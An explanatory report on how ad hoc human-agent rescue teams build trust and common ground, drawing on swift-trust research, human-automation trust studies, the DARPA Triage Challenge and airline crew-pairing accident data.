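# Autonomous Agents in Instant Teams: Building Common Ground Without a Shared History of Trust

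## What is an instant team, and why add an autonomous agent to one?

An instant team forms at short notice, for a limited task, from members with little or no history together. Researchers also use the terms "ad hoc teams" and "temporary groups". Such teams are common in disaster response. When a building collapses, several services send whoever is on shift, and people who have never met search the rubble together. Film crews and hospital resuscitation teams often work the same way. In recent years engineers have started to put software agents and robots on such teams, which makes an old problem harder. Members of a long-standing crew know from experience whom they can rely on, and for what, but members of an instant team have to rely on one another, and now perhaps on a machine, from the first minute.

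*Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) is the classic account of these groups. TheorizeIt (2019), an online catalogue of theories, quotes its description of a temporary group as having a "finite life span", a shared and fairly clear goal, and a need for tightly coordinated activity to succeed. Blomqvist and Cook, in *Swift Trust*, recall the more colloquial name, "organizational one-night stands", and add that the relative strangers who do the work succeed to varying degrees.

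Members of an instant team are strangers, or nearly so, and they work to a deadline. They are uncertain about the task because, for example, nobody has dealt with this particular building collapse before. Their work is interdependent, so one member's delay affects the others. They are also unlikely to work together again, so the prospect of needing a colleague's help later gives them little reason to treat her well. Each of these conditions is common on its own, but together they make members depend on people they have not had time to know. Strangers with six months ahead of them can get acquainted, and a crew that has worked together for ten years can meet a very tight deadline without much discussion.

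Instant teams contrast with standing teams. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of relay runners, who get through a tight sequence of actions because they have trained hard for exactly that sequence. In practice the two kinds mix. A fire crew that has served together for years is a standing team, and it becomes part of an instant team when a commander pairs it with a medic from elsewhere.

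People can also work at the same time toward the same goal without being a team in the sense used here. Klein and colleagues count work as joint activity only if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends significantly on what the other does. Two researchers who each write half a paper and combine the halves at the end have worked in parallel. Two search crews that each clear half of a site and compare notes afterwards are doing much the same. If one crew finds a gas leak that closes a stairwell to the other, the second crew's work then depends on what the first found.

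Drivers in traffic are strangers who will probably never meet, yet they coordinate fairly well by following official and informal rules. They are not a team, because they share almost no goal beyond protecting themselves. Members of an instant team are also strangers, but they must coordinate to reach a single goal under time pressure, and their tasks depend on each other much more closely than those of drivers.

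### A search team at a collapsed building

For example, a team of four might be searching a partly collapsed apartment block. The incident commander, a fire officer, decides who goes where and is responsible for the result. The medic comes from a different service in the next county. A drone agent flies over and into the building, choosing its own route and using ordinary and thermal cameras to look for people. A planning agent takes in everyone's reports and proposes which part of the building to search next. It runs on a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. None of the four has worked with any of the others.

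The drone and the planner are autonomous agents, which are software, with or without a robot body, that pursues goals and chooses actions without step-by-step instruction. A drone told to "find people in the east wing" qualifies if it works out the rest itself, but a drone that a pilot steers does not. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies with human participants, uses "agent" in nearly the same way, for systems that perceive, reason and act within their environment.

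A human-agent team has at least one person and one autonomous agent whose work towards a goal is interdependent. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles, also requires social interaction and distinct roles. The search team meets both definitions, though the planning agent is a less clear case than the drone. The planning agent is a tool if the commander only glances at its suggestions, but it counts as a teammate here when the medic's report changes its plan and its plan changes where the medic goes next.

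Trust and common ground are also central to this report. Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions without being able to monitor or control them. The medic shows it when she crawls into a gap in the rubble because the drone agent has marked a living person there. She cannot check the report from outside, and she is the one at risk if it is wrong. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a joint activity share and know they share. If the commander radios that there is a casualty on the first floor, a British medic would climb a flight of stairs, while an American one would stay at street level. Even when the commander and the medic count floors the same way, one of them still has to stop and ask if neither knows that they do.

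To prevent confusion over floor numbers, the organisers of one recent competition for rescue robots ruled that level 1 meant the ground floor in every casualty report.

### What the agents are for

The simplest reason to add agents to a rescue is that there are too few people. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal at an urban search and rescue training site in Virginia, where role players and two manikins stood in for some two dozen victims of a 13-vehicle pileup. In the ten minutes before the two responding medics went in, two drones and three four-legged robots located and photographed victims, estimated their injuries with an algorithm, and sent the results to the medics' tablets as a map. The head start matters because certain patients live if a medic reaches them within ten minutes and die otherwise, according to Derek Paley, who leads the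 University of Maryland group that built the system. The second reason is danger. An Air Force research official told Tucker that medics who rush in after a chemical release may become casualties themselves, so she would send the robots first.

The rehearsal was preparation for the final of the Triage Challenge, a three-year contest run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), drones started each run in the part of the contest that paired medics with machines, and the medics and ground robots followed. Competitors did not know the course layout in advance, and DARPA planned runs of at most 30 minutes. Each team had at least an hour with the medics beforehand to show them how the phone app worked. At a minimum, the app had to give each casualty's location,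 mark the case as urgent or non-urgent, and flag severe bleeding or trouble breathing.

DARPA required the machines to find casualties and judge their condition without human help. Crew members could not mark a casualty on an image, and they could not confirm or overrule a triage category that the system proposed. So a medic who had known the system for perhaps an hour had to decide whether to trust and act on judgements that nobody had reviewed.

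RoboScout, the Maryland team, won the top prize of 1.5 million dollars in November 2026. Its drones covered the open ground while its robot dogs went into buildings and basements. Herschbach's *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (2026) describes the colour-coded pins that appeared on the medics' tablets as victims were found. RoboScout and its medics found every casualty DARPA had placed, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), which draws on reporting by Ars Technica. Medics without the technology found about half. Tecnoandroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* says the comparison group was two medics working alone.

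The gap between all and about half is large, and it is good evidence that drones and robots help a couple of medics find people. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams, which seems too strong. The rules allowed the assisted medics up to ten machines and a supporting crew of up to six, so comparing them with two unaided medics cannot show what six extra searchers would have achieved. Half of the composite score also went to the machines' own speed and accuracy in locating and classifying casualties, and only 20% depended directly on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time.

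The contest also does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because nobody ran the same machines with medics who had used them for a year. Every team had the same minimum of an hour with the medics, and RoboScout had already tested its system in several exercises with an Air Force trauma training centre.

The final also shows how loosely the word "autonomous" fits in the field. RoboScout's crew steered by hand for almost 40% of each run, just under the limit for a bonus that DARPA gave to systems running autonomously at least 60% of the time. A medic may therefore be relying on a pilot she barely knows when she thinks she is relying on the robot.

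The evidence for the planning agent comes from simulation. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling in Victim Search Missions* (2026), a language model uses clues about where victims might be to set priorities for the cells of a search map, and an optimiser turns those priorities into a drone schedule. The priorities change as time passes and observations arrive. The system found all five simulated victims in each of five runs. Three search methods that did not use the clues found none, which is perhaps unsurprising. A version in which the language model assigned the drones directly completed only two of the five runs. This result is a reason to keep an optimiser between the model and the aircraft, though five runs is a small number.

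How a commander would respond to such a planner's advice is a separate question. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) at least includes the operator in its evaluation. In its simulated mission, one drone looks for body heat from 10 to 30 metres up while another maintains the communications link, and the researchers measure the operator's mental workload as well as survivors found.

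The general case for mixing people and agents is that their strengths are complementary. Wang and colleagues credit agents with fast computation and pattern recognition at scale, and people with contextual understanding, ethical judgement and the ability to adapt to uncertainty. They also want people to make the final decision when the stakes are high. At the collapsed building, this division seems natural enough. The drone agent covers ground, the planner tracks forty reports at once, the medic knows what a grey face means, and the commander makes the decisions.

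But each new member also adds coordination work, meaning time and effort spent on working together rather than on the search. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics* lists building and maintaining common ground among the main difficulties of such teams, and cites a warning from Johnson and colleagues that more autonomy can hurt a team's performance if designers neglect how the members' tasks depend on one another. For example, the drone agent might abandon the east wing for a sensible reason, without telling anyone, just as the commander sends the medic there to meet it. A more capable drone would not fix that, and might make it worse, since it would change its plans more often.

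### Three lines of research

Three groups of researchers have worked on parts of this problem, mostly separately. In organisational studies, Meyerson and colleagues asked how members of temporary groups manage to trust each other without a shared past. Their answer, swift trust, is still being studied, and *Swift Trust in Temporary Systems* (2025) is a systematic review of the research. In the study of language, Herbert Clark analysed the coordination that ordinary conversation requires. Klein and colleagues (2005) extended his analysis to relay races, highway traffic and football coaching, and then to the design of software and robotic agents. In artificial intelligence, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged their field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010) to build agents that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without a strategy worked out in advance, a problem now known as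 ad hoc teamwork.

They differ in whom they expect to adjust. The organisational work concerns people assessing other people. Stone and colleagues expect the agent to adjust, so it has to be ready for many types of teammate, while Klein and colleagues expect this of every party, human or not. At the collapsed building, all of this has to happen at once, within minutes.

Studies of that situation are scarce. Wang and colleagues found that research on human-agent teams clusters around how roles are assigned and how teams later develop, while team formation remains "significantly underexplored". An instant team has almost no time to form. Rescue is also a minor setting in this literature. Of the 101 articles in *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, 68 were empirical. More than half of those came from the military and defence, and over 70% came from that domain, games or teaching. The articles also stop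 at 2021, before language-model agents like the planner were in wide use. Much of the evidence on how the medic should take the drone agent's first report therefore has to come from studies of soldiers, gamers and students.

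## What do people go on when they must trust a stranger, human or machine?

Members of a long-standing crew rely on experience-based trust, also called knowledge-based trust, which forms as they watch how a particular teammate behaves. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman listed three qualities that people judge in a teammate, and their list is still among the most widely used. Ability is skill at the task in question. Integrity is keeping to acceptable principles, which in practice mostly means keeping promises. Benevolence is caring about the other party beyond one's own gain.

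All of this takes repeated observation, and a search through rubble allows very little. Suppose the medic is about to crawl under a slab because the drone agent has marked a casualty there. The drone has marked four others, and she found all four where the map put them. A drone that is right 95% of the time would get all four right about 81% of the time, while one that is right only 70% of the time would still do so about 24% of the time. Four correct reports are therefore only a little over three times as likely from the better drone as from the worse one.

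The few observations she gets are also hard to interpret. If she reaches a marked spot and finds nobody, the camera may have detected a warm pipe instead of a person, or the survivor may have crawled away. Nobody has searched this building before, so nobody knows how many errors a competent drone would make in it. Some errors never come to light. If the drone misses a buried man, the commander sends no one to him, and the medic never learns of the mistake. Integrity and benevolence are even harder to judge, because she would have to see promises made and kept.

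### Trust brought in from outside

Meyerson and colleagues noticed that members of temporary groups do not wait for this evidence. They trust their teammates provisionally from the start, before any experience of them, on grounds such as role, category or reputation. Meyerson and colleagues called this swift trust. People in such groups "often act as if trust were in place", and acting this way can help create trust, since a newcomer who sees everyone else relying on one another has good reason to join in.

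Members of an instant team have to base their trust on something other than a teammate's record. *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members* (Robert, Dennis and Hung, 2009) uses five of the six bases of trust listed in a review by Roderick Kramer, who also co-wrote the swift trust chapter. It leaves out the sixth, a history of dealings with the person, which an instant team lacks.

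Role is the most familiar of the five bases for trust. The commander hands a casualty to the medic because she is a medic, without asking how she did in training. Rules let people predict one another whoever they are. If every service on the site withdraws on the same whistle signal, nobody needs to know the person blowing the whistle. A third party can pass trust along, as when a firefighter the commander has known for years vouches for the new medic. Disposition is the trusting person's general readiness to trust people, learned from promises that others kept or broke. People also sort strangers into categories, by profession, gender, accent or jacket colour, and usually give the benefit of the doubt to a stranger from their own group.

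Meyerson and colleagues also expected swift trust to form faster when people deal with each other as roles rather than as personalities, and to suffer when roles blur. So trust may be weaker in a team whose drone sometimes searches, sometimes triages and sometimes gives directions. They expected a small labour pool to speed up swift trust too. Rescue services in neighbouring counties may send the same forty people to every large incident, and in a pool that size a bad reputation spreads even if no two people expect to work together again.

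Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2020), in *How to create trust quickly*, compared seven possible bases of trust in a survey of 172 project managers, who work in temporary teams. The bases related to the team's composition had the strongest effects. Reputation and institutional standing, such as qualifications, mattered much less. Members' deliberate efforts to speed up trust, such as looking for early signals of trustworthiness or acting as though trust already existed, were largely irrelevant. This casts some doubt on the idea that acting as if one trusts makes trust real. But the managers were describing projects that give people some time to get acquainted, so the survey is weak evidence about the first ten minutes of a rescue.

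### Tom, Jane and Peter

Robert and colleagues wanted to observe the shift from imported trust to experience-based trust as it happened. They tested only two of the five bases, disposition and category. Their participants were 203 business undergraduates at a large American state university, who were 22 years old on average and took part for course credit.

Each participant first took a "perceptual style test", reporting which image they noticed first in eight optical illusions by M. C. Escher. The test was fake, and the computer told every participant that they were "grounding-oriented", meaning they took in the overall impression before the details. The researchers wanted a group with no history so that participants would have no existing opinions about its members. A questionnaire then asked whether most people are honest and do what they say they will, and whether grounding-oriented people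 are more trustworthy than "figural-oriented" ones.

Next the participants read about three management students, Tom, Jane and Peter, who had two weeks to build a website for business-school applicants. Tom was grounding-oriented, like the participants, while Jane and Peter were figural-oriented. The participants then rated how risky the project seemed, how much they trusted each student, and how willing they would be to depend on each. Any trust they reported could only be swift trust, because none of the students had done anything yet.

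The participants then read a transcript of the group at work. Tom cares about everyone but is not very capable. He promises Jane a list of links, forgets it, and at the end volunteers to finish the job so that nobody's grade will suffer. Peter is able. He announces that his pages will be online that night and then admits that he has not started, though the finished pages load perfectly. The day before the deadline, he leaves to take his girlfriend to a sports event. Jane does what she promised but makes mistakes. Some participants read these exchanges as a series of meetings, and others read the same words as e-mails between three universities. Finally, the participants imagined joining the group for a second project, worth 15% of their own grade and 5% of the others', and gave their ratings again.

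The table gives standardised coefficients from the two statistical models. A value of 0.317 means that participants whose disposition to trust was one standard deviation above average gave trust ratings about a third of a standard deviation higher, with the other factors held constant.

| Predictor of trust in a character | Before the transcript | After the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust people | 0.317 | 0.034 (not significant) |
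| Favouring one's own "perceptual" group | 0.132 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Character's perceived ability | not in the model | 0.422 |
| Character's perceived integrity | not in the model | 0.298 |
| Character's perceived benevolence | not in the model | 0.138 |

What the participants brought with them mattered only until they had seen some behaviour. Ability and integrity counted for more than benevolence, which seems reasonable for people with a deadline. But participants' initial willingness to depend on a character still predicted their willingness after the transcript (0.217), over and above what they had learned from it. Robert and colleagues think that people interpret new behaviour in light of their first guess and give more weight to whatever confirms it. If so, a wrong first guess is a problem because it keeps affecting trust after the reasons for it have stopped mattering.

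It is unclear how far these findings generalise. The participants only read about strangers and imagined working with them. The transcript packed two weeks of unusually revealing conduct into a few minutes of reading, which is more than the medic will see of the drone all day. Participants also answered a trust question about each character's "track record" before any of the characters had one. The analysis treated each participant's three ratings as separate cases, which tends to make results look firmer than they are. The group coefficient pools the ratings of all three characters, though only Tom shared the reader's label, so it does not show that Tom himself started with more trust.

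Even if the results are accepted as they stand, the imported bases explained little. In the first model, trust and risk together with the control variables accounted for about 16% of the variation in willingness to depend on a character, compared with 56% in the second. The story left out three of the five bases, including role, which Meyerson and colleagues considered especially important. A test in which Peter was a licensed paramedic and Tom a volunteer might have produced quite different results.

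### When trust is enough to act on

Mayer and colleagues proposed that people weigh their trust in someone against the risk they see in the situation, and act on that trust when it is greater than the risk.

On a seven-point scale, the medic's trust in the drone agent's reports is 4.5. If she rates the risk of crawling into the gap at 4 on the same scale, her trust exceeds the risk and she goes in. If she rates the risk at 5, she stays out, though she trusts the drone just as much. Someone could try to raise her trust above 5, but that is slow and needs evidence that nobody has. Someone could instead lower the risk with a second pass of the thermal camera, a colleague on the radio and a rope, or a prop under the slab. If any of these brings the risk down to 4, she goes in with the trust she already has.

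The idea that people weigh trust against perceived risk is useful for an instant team, since risk is often easier to change in five minutes than trust is. But Robert and colleagues' data give it less support than their main result suggests. They subtracted perceived risk from trust and found that the difference predicted willingness to depend on a character, with coefficients of 0.372 before the transcript and 0.555 after it. Their correlation tables show that this came from trust, which correlated with willingness at 0.406 and then 0.716. Perceived risk correlated with willingness at −0.069 and −0.060, which is close to zero. The e-mail version made the project seem riskier than the meeting version did, before the transcript (an average of 3.43 against 2.69) and after it (4.17 against 3.75), yet by the second measurement the e-mail version had no visible connection with willingness.

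Perhaps the risk of a poor mark on a website was too mild to deter anyone, and the risk from an unstable concrete slab would be enough to do so. The rule also assumes that a 4 for risk is equivalent to a 4 for trust, which nothing guarantees, so it is best read as a statement about direction. Finally, the rule concerns the risk people perceive, which a confident voice on the radio can lower without making the slab any more stable.

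### Does swift trust extend to machines?

Haring, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Applying the swift trust model to human-robot teaming*, extended the idea to robots. They proposed that four things contribute to swift trust in a robot: the setting, imported information, the person's own tendency to trust, and surface cues, which are anything an onlooker can observe about the robot, such as its size or shape. They proposed the model before there was evidence for it, and a year later Patel, Phillips and Lazzara (2022), in *Updating the paradigm*, were still planning a study of how surface cues and imported information affect swift trust in robots.

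*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) argues that a person can have confidence in a machine that does not itself understand trust, but cannot trust it, and that people blame the maker when such a machine fails. On the definition used here, the medic does trust the drone, but the objection has some force for the bases of trust. Ability applies easily to a drone. Integrity and benevolence apply only if they mean something like acting in line with the user's values and goals, which is roughly how the paper explains them, and in that case the medic is partly judging the people who built the drone.

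Some of the bases for trusting a human stranger carry over to machines better than others. A medic's role is informative because the title requires an exam and a licence, but the label "planning agent" comes with no such guarantee. Rules carry over better, since a machine can follow a reporting format more consistently than a tired person. A third party can vouch for a drone as well as for a colleague, though the drone's software may have been updated since. A person's disposition to trust also seems to carry over well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation expected more of an AI system before it had answered any questions.

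How much people trust a stranger depends partly on whether they think it is a human or a machine. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) found that people are biased against robot partners compared with human ones. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, a short review, report that teams generally trust a new human member more than a new AI one. They also describe an interview study in which participants who thought they had worked with an AI said that its presence made a shared understanding harder to build. The "AI" was a person, so the complaint must have come from the label. But in a chess task, people trusted suggestions from an AI more than suggestions from humans, presumably because people know that computers are better at chess.

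In older experiments by Mary Dzindolet and her co-workers, summarised by Abbass and colleagues, people with no experience of an automated aid tended to assume that it was trustworthy, and relied on it even where their own judgement was better. This is compatible with the Air Force finding, because Dzindolet's participants trusted the aid more than its performance deserved, while the Air Force comparison was with trust in a human partner. A medic can trust the drone less than she would trust a human scout and still trust it more than its performance deserves.

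Trust calibration means matching trust to what the trusted party can actually do. It fails through misuse, when a person relies on an aid that performs worse than she does, or disuse, when she ignores one that performs better. An instant team is badly placed to avoid either. Bonnie Muir, whose work on calibration Abbass and colleagues draw on, recommended training people in how the automation works, giving them figures on its competence, showing them its intentions and allowing them ample chances to interact with it. Only the figures and the intentions fit into a few minutes, and a briefing could cover them.

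### What happens to first trust

Dzindolet's participants trusted the aid at first, but after using it for a while they relied on it less, even where it outperformed them. This disuse disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own. Schmutz and colleagues report the same decline for AI teammates: people overestimate them at first, and trust falls as their real performance becomes clear, while in all-human teams trust tends to build. This claim rests on a handful of studies, all from before mid-2024. The size of the decline depends on how much people overestimated the AI at first, so there is no reason to expect the same decline with every generation of agents.

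People also bring past experience with other machines. Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, isolated the effect of that experience with a game. A participant and a software agent shared the job of transcribing 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 words over five rounds. They could not talk, and each chose how many words to do without knowing the other's choice. Each paid one unit per word. If their combined total reached the target, they split a reward of 1.75 units per word in the target. Otherwise, both lost what they had spent.

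In the first round, a participant can think quite well of a partner and still sensibly do some of its work. If she does three of the six words and her partner does the other three, she earns 5.25 and spends 3, for a gain of 2.25. If the partner does only two, she loses 3. Doing a fourth word gives her a gain of 1.25 in either case, so the extra word is worth doing if she thinks the chance of being one word short is above about 19%.

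Participants played two games. In the first, 98 had a fair partner that did half the work and added a word whenever the team failed. Another 102 had a partner that did less than its share and was more likely to do even less if the participant covered for it. In the second game, both groups had the same new partner, an agent that did half the work at first, then predicted the participant's choice and did the rest. After one round, participants who had played with the fair partner rated their trust in the new one at 4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.11 in the other group. The gap shrank over the remaining rounds. Hafızoğlu and Sen call the rating after round one initial trust, but participants had already seen the new agent work once, so the effect may have been larger before any contact.

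The difference in behaviour lasted longer than the difference in opinion. In the last round, the participants with a bad past were still doing 58% of the target, compared with 52% for the others. Over the whole game, they duplicated about 3.6 words and earned 10.6 units, compared with 1.8 words and 14.5 units for the others. The new agent did less whenever the participant did more, so a wary participant could easily think it was slacking off. Nobody played the second game without playing the first, so it is unclear whether good experience raised trust, bad experience lowered it, or both.

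Biswas and colleagues found a similar carry-over when a single AI system moved between jobs. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant that the researchers set to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each of the ten items in a job, participants could answer alone or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one job, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though skill at picture questions is poor evidence of skill at grammar.

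Within a job, they adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Suppose the medic starts out 80% confident in the planner, about as firmly as if she had already seen ten of its answers. One wrong answer should lower her confidence to about 73%, but at half speed it falls only to about 76%. The difference hardly matters on a long job, because the evidence keeps coming. In a thirty-minute search, though, she may rely on her starting guess throughout, and that guess may come from her experience with an unrelated chatbot, such as one that once helped her with a tax form.

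The newest study, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, October 2026), put an AI teammate called Alex Ivy into 17 student teams with 48 consenting members for five weeks, with about ten minutes of team chat each week. Alex ran on a Google language model and chose for itself when to speak. It challenged hasty agreement in nine teams and encouraged quiet members in eight. Students' trust in AI before the study predicted neither how helpful they found Alex nor how their ratings changed. Ratings followed what Alex did that week, and earlier impressions had no detectable effect.

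This doesn't settle the matter. Nixon and colleagues measured how helpful students found Alex, not how willing they were to be vulnerable, and students discussing a class exercise risk very little. With 48 people, a modest effect of prior attitudes could easily have gone undetected. Students also gave their first rating after the first session, when they had already watched Alex for ten minutes, a third of the time DARPA allowed for a whole rescue run. They found Alex more helpful in weeks when it wrote more, but no one checked whether it was also right more often. A planner could earn trust in the same way, by writing more.

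The study also suggests that early judgments of a teammate can mislead. Students rated the encouraging version of Alex less helpful in every session, and some called it a yes-man. Yet the teams that had it began with lower ratings of their own collaboration than the other teams and ended with higher ones. An instant team would have broken up long before that reversal. Nixon and colleagues cannot say whether Alex helped or whether the teams bonded over putting up with it.

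Together, these studies suggest that past experience and general attitudes affect trust most at the very start and matter less as people watch the agent work. Robert and colleagues found the same for human characters. This shift would help a team that had a week together, but an instant team may not have that long.

### New pairs in the cockpit

None of these experiments shows whether real teams do worse work when they start on imported trust alone. Airline accident records come closer to an answer, because airlines constantly pair pilots who have never flown together. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors played a part. Where records existed, 11 of 15 accidents happened on the captain and first officer's first day together, and 7 of 16 on their first flight.

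Those figures need to be compared with the share of ordinary flights that have a new pair at the controls. If that share were 44%, chance alone would predict 7 out of 16. The Safety Board estimated the share from the average length of a pairing. For example, if pairs stay together for ten flights, one flight in ten is a first. Its estimates for four airlines in 1993 ranged from 2.8% to 10.5% of flights. For first days it had figures from only two airlines, 6.8% and 30.3%. Even using the highest estimate in each case, chance would put about 2 of the 16 accidents on a first flight and 4 or 5 of the 15 on a first day, far fewer than the record shows.

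But the records have gaps, and only the first-flight result holds up under the worst-case assumption about them. Investigators had no information on first flights for 21 of the 37 accidents. If none of those 21 was a first flight, the share drops to 7 in 37, or 19%, which is still nearly double the highest airline figure. The same assumption for first days gives 11 in 37, about 30%, which is no more than the ordinary rate at the small passenger airline.

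Inexperience may be part of the cause, along with unfamiliarity. Of the 32 first officers whose service records the Safety Board had, 17 were in their first year in that seat at the airline, and people new to a job are more often new to their partners. A 1986 NASA simulator experiment avoided this problem by giving every crew the same scenario, and crews that had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews that had not.

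A new pair of airline pilots has a lot of imported trust, because their roles are strict, their procedures are the same at every base, and each knows that the other has passed the same checks. The pilots in the accidents were therefore very likely willing to rely on each other. In 31 of the 37 accidents, one pilot failed to catch or challenge a mistake by the other. The review does not break those failures down by how long the pair had flown together, but a first officer on her first flight with a captain cannot tell whether an early descent is an error or just how he flies.

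## What is common ground, and how does it let strangers coordinate?

A first officer who cannot tell her captain's errors from his habits may trust him completely, but she lacks common ground with him about how he flies. If he mentions at the gate that he likes to start descending early, she knows it, he knows that she knows it, and she can reserve her challenge for a descent that is early even for him. If a colleague tells her privately instead, she has the same information, but the captain does not know she has it. He cannot tell whether her silence means she expected the descent or failed to notice it.

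The idea of common ground comes from the study of conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts with two pianists who have to play the same Mozart duet and match each other's entrances, tempo and loudness. They cannot begin without assuming a great deal of shared knowledge, and they have to update those assumptions from moment to moment. Conversation takes the same work. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, and stumbles over the last word. She repeats "have a car?", he says yes, and only then does she answer no. Clark and Brennan argue that he had not managed to ask his question until she understood it, even though he had finished the sentence, and that both of them had to work to get there. The speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

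Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It succeeds when both parties believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so the standard is higher when more is at stake. A nod is enough for gossip, but when someone reads out the number of a book, the listener repeats it and the speaker confirms it.

People also want positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so until somebody complains. That evidence can be an "uh huh", the listener's steady attention, or a fitting reply. If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, a conversation would never end. A fitting reply avoids this because it shows understanding and moves the conversation forward at the same time.

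Speakers and listeners divide this work to keep the total low. A speaker who is unsure what the listener knows will often offer a rough description in a questioning tone and let the listener help. A commander who has just met a medic can reasonably say "The stairwell by the, uh, laundry?" because he does not yet know what she would call it.

### From conversation to teamwork

Klein and colleagues think that all joint work needs a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate. People who enter it agree to sometimes put their own goals aside for the joint one. They also agree to be reasonably predictable, to repair common ground when they notice it weakening, and to tell the others before they drop out.

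In their example of a two-car convoy, Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because she knows the way. If she has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than usual and avoids clever shortcuts. But suppose a friend arranged it, and Bob is not sure that Alice agreed. When she takes several side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave, and she then circles back to look for him. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. Klein and colleagues conclude that a compact is hard to arrange by proxy.

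This matters for instant teams because someone outside the team usually assembles them. A dispatcher can tell the commander that the medic is excellent, but not whether she has agreed to wait at the bottom of the stairs until he calls. The commander and the medic have to settle that themselves, though it may take only ten seconds.

A compact can also be weak. Klein and colleagues mention international peacekeeping missions, whose members may find it hard to maintain one across distance and culture. Some teams respond by simplifying their plans because they know they can't manage complicated interaction. This seems sensible for an instant team, which is more likely to carry out a plan with two handovers than one with six, even though the simpler plan is less efficient in theory.

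Joint work also depends on interpredictability, each party's ability to predict the others' actions well enough to coordinate. The commander needs a fair idea of how long the medic will spend with a casualty before he sends a stretcher crew in after her. Shared procedures help, partly because they make silence informative. If everyone calls out when they find a survivor, the commander can infer from a quiet corridor that the searchers have found nobody so far, but a newcomer who does not know the rule cannot.

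Directability is one party's ability to change what another is doing as conditions change. The commander uses it when he calls the medic off the third floor and she comes down.

Common ground supports both abilities, and it also lets people be brief. When a relay runner says "stick", the next runner knows to put a hand back for the baton. Klein and colleagues describe an operation in which a senior anaesthetist came back into the room, looked at the monitors and said the patient was "nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. The resident replied that this was better than bradycardic, or too slow. From that reply, the senior anaesthetist could gather that the patient's heart rate had dropped dangerously while he was away and that the resident's treatment had raised it a little too much.

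Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into three parts. The first is what the parties bring with them: general knowledge, the conventions of their trade, and whatever they know about each other's training and habits. Members of an instant team may share many trade conventions and still know nothing about one another's habits.

The next part of common ground is the public events so far, meaning what has happened since the work began. An instant team that starts together is no worse off here than a standing crew, since everyone saw the same opening minutes. Someone who arrives twenty minutes in has missed them, so the others have to tell her, for example, that a staircase they climbed has since collapsed.

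The last part of common ground is the current state of the activity, which people learn from the scene in front of them and from objects such as a marked-up map.

Klein and colleagues list roles, routines, skills, goals and "stance" among the things team members most need to know about each other. Stance covers a person's present condition, such as fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. It may be the easiest of these for an instant team to overlook. A medic's jacket shows her role, which is a rough guide to her skills and goals, but it doesn't show that she is in the fourteenth hour of her shift.

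### What a new team can coordinate by

Clark used the term "coordination device" for whatever leads people to expect the same next move from each other. One such device is precedent, the expectations a group has built up through its own work, which a new team doesn't have. Surgeons, for example, may settle early in an operation how thoroughly to seal a vessel and then keep to that standard without discussing it again.

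Salience coordinates a team when the state of the work makes the next step obvious, as when a surgeon exposes a piece of anatomy and everyone at the table knows what follows. Klein and colleagues expect long-practised teams to coordinate mainly this way, because it needs so little talk. A new team can rely on salience only in part. Two firefighters from different towns may look at the same smoke and reach the same conclusion, but the medic beside them may not know what the smoke means.

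Strangers therefore have to rely more on convention and explicit agreement. Convention includes everything from written regulations to a profession's unwritten habits. Drivers, for example, have no precedents with each other, yet they pass within a metre or two at high speed. They rely on traffic rules and on signals that every car can produce, such as indicators, brake lights, and the quick pumping of the brakes that warns the car behind of trouble ahead. Drivers can also signal that they are leaving the compact. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital can switch on the hazard lights, and other drivers then stop expecting normal behaviour from that car.

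Traffic is an easy case in one respect, though, because a driver needs to predict little more than where the next car will be in a few seconds, and can do this without knowing why it is turning. The medic has to predict what the commander will want if the second casualty turns out to be worse off than the first. Conventions may also differ between services without anyone realising it. If one service uses a long whistle blast to mean "get out" and another uses it to mean "be quiet and listen", a responder from one will confidently misread the other's signal.

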